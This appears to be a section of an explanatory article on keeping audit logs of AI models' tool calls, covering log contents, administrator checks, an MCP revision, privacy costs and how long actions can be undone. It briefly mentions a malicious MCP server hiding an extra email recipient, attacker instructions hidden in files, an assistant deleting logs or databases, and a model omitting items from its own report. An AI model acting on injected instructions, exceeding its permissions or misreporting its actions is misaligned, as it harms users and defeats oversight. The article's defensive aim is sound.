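The assistant's software can keep a better record than the model, because every tool call passes through it. Suppose a user asks Claude to delete an old draft of a lease, and Claude moves the file to Drive's trash. A useful entry might look like this:

| Item | Example | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 December 2026, 14:32 UTC | Claude's software and Drive |
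| Request | "Delete the old draft of my lease" | Claude's software |
| Tool | Google Drive connector, move to trash | Claude's software; Drive records the action and the app's ID |
| Full inputs | The file's ID | Claude's software and Drive |
| Data read first | The names of three files and the text of two | Claude's software; Drive may record each file opened |
| Approval | The user, after a prompt showing the file's name | Claude's software |
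| Result | File moved to trash | Drive, which reports it to Claude |
| How to reverse it | Restore from the trash by 3 January 2027 | Claude's software, using Drive's rules |

The approval line should show whether approval came from a user clicking "approve", a standing "Always allow" setting or a classifier in auto mode. Otherwise, someone investigating the deletion won't know whether to change a setting or read prompts more carefully.

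Neither Google nor Anthropic can produce the whole log entry alone, because Google doesn't receive the user's request and Anthropic has to rely on the service for the result. The two records can also be checked against each other. With postmark-mcp, the assistant's record of each email would have looked correct, and only the email service's log contained the hidden extra recipient.

The log also has to be stored where the assistant can't change it. A coding assistant that can edit any file on a computer could delete a log stored there, by mistake or because an attacker told it to.

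### What subscribers and companies can check

Individual subscribers mostly have to piece together what happened from the chat and the connected service. Administrators can often search the activity of many users at once:

| Assistant | What an individual can check | What a company administrator may also have |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The chat, labels such as "Talked to Gmail", and the steps listed in deep research | Activity logs and exported conversations on the Enterprise plan |
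| Claude | The chat, including details of the tool calls | Activity logs and exported conversations on the Enterprise plan |
| Gemini | The chat, the sources under an answer, and saved Gemini activity | Gemini conversations in Vault, Google's archive for Workspace |

A company that needs to investigate connector use should check whether its exports include the full inputs of each call. An exported conversation without those inputs might show that Claude used Gmail but not whom it emailed.

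For individuals, the chat may be the only record of both what they asked for and what the assistant did. If they delete it to protect their privacy, they can still check Drive's trash or Gmail's sent folder, but neither shows the request that led to the action.

Giving the assistant its own Google account limits the files it can reach, and Drive would also record its changes under that account's name. An individual would then have much of the information a Workspace administrator gets from the app ID, without needing a special log.

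### What MCP's revision changed

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a feature called Logging, which lets a server send the assistant messages about its work, such as a warning that a search has failed. The July 2026 revision deprecated it. According to the specification, Logging will keep working for at least twelve months, but developers should not use it in new software.

Users lose little protection without this logging. It helped developers find faults, but each server chose what to report, so a malicious server could leave a theft out of its logs.

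The revision also makes independent records easier to keep. The assistant's software now sends its name and version with each request, instead of only when it connects. Together with the tool name in the header, this lets a server or a company's gateway record, using that request alone, which product called "delete_file". But the software reports its own name, so a dishonest program could claim to be Claude. The OAuth client is better evidence, because the login service issues the token to it.

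The revision doesn't require servers to save any of this, nor does it require assistants to send the user's request or a record of who approved the call. It also removed sessions, and with them an ID that servers could use to group related calls. Reconstructing a whole task from a server's records now requires another way to link the calls.

### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A complete log of an assistant's work would be worth stealing, because a thief might find private information in it without breaking into the inbox. The log would include the text of any email the assistant sent, as well as its search terms, which may contain a diagnosis or a salary.

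Logs also create a legal risk for companies. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, the law firm Redgrave is concerned that the other side in a lawsuit could demand files as potentially relevant because a log shows Copilot opened them, even briefly, while answering a question. Microsoft also stores Copilot's full responses in separate compliance records, so deleting a sensitive document doesn't necessarily remove what Copilot wrote about it.

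One compromise is to log the full inputs for calls that send or change something, but only file names and IDs for calls that read files. An investigator could then see exactly what left the account, without the log holding a second copy of every document. But if a file had changed since then, the investigator might not be able to recover the text the assistant had seen, including any hidden instructions. Recording the file's version number would help as long as the service still had that version.

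The law gives consumers little help. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, but an assistant that handles a household's email doesn't normally count as high-risk. Under EU data protection law, people can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. That may include records of tool calls, but the law doesn't specifically require the company to create them. In the United States, the clearest duties apply to particular fields. Korman gives the example of HIPAA, the health privacy law, since health organisations may rely on Microsoft's log to show who had access to patients' data.

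### What can be undone, and for how long

Once a user knows what happened, the next question is whether it can be reversed. Many actions can, but often only for a limited time:

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Move a Drive file to the trash | Restore it within 30 days | Nothing, if the user notices in time |
| Overwrite text in a Google Doc | Restore an earlier version | Good edits made since then, which the user has to add again |
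| Change code | Return to an earlier version in git | Damage from code that has already run |
| Delete a Railway volume | Restore it within 48 hours | Disruption until the data is back |
| Share a file | Remove the other person's access | Any copy they have made |
| Send an email or submit a form | Contact the recipient | The message, and anything the recipient has done because of it |

Version control systems such as Git can restore only what the programmer has saved to them. Git can bring back a deleted file, but not an hour of work that hadn't yet been saved to it or a customer database that was never part of the project. A database needs its own backup, stored where a request that deletes the database can't also delete the backup. PocketOS's visible backups were not stored this way. The assistant also shouldn't have a key to the backup.

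Because deleted data can be restored only for a limited time, noticing a deletion promptly is as important as having a backup. If a Drive deletion went unnoticed for 72 days, as the Philadelphia tip did, the file would have left the trash 42 days earlier. A company's administrator could still find a record of the deletion, since Google lets them search up to 180 days of activity in the audit log. OpenAI took 10 days to discover one of its incidents and 22 to discover another. Both delays would be short enough to recover a file from Drive's trash but far too long for Railway's 48-hour limit.

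An assistant could send its user a weekly list of everything it had deleted, overwritten or shared. The software would have to compile the list from the tool calls, so that the model couldn't leave anything out. If deleted files stayed in the trash for 30 days, the user would have at least 23 days after getting the list to restore them. People would probably read one short list more carefully than dozens of prompts, but a deletion that becomes permanent in two days needs an immediate message, like the one Railway sends.

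A list won't help with an email, because the recipient may read it within seconds. But the assistant's software could hold each message in an outbox for ten minutes and notify the user, much as Railway delays a deletion. In the lease example, the user would have ten minutes to notice that the message was going to the wrong Ana. The delay would be a nuisance when someone is waiting for a reply, so the user should be able to skip it. A user who was asleep would miss the notification, and would still need a short list of approved recipients.
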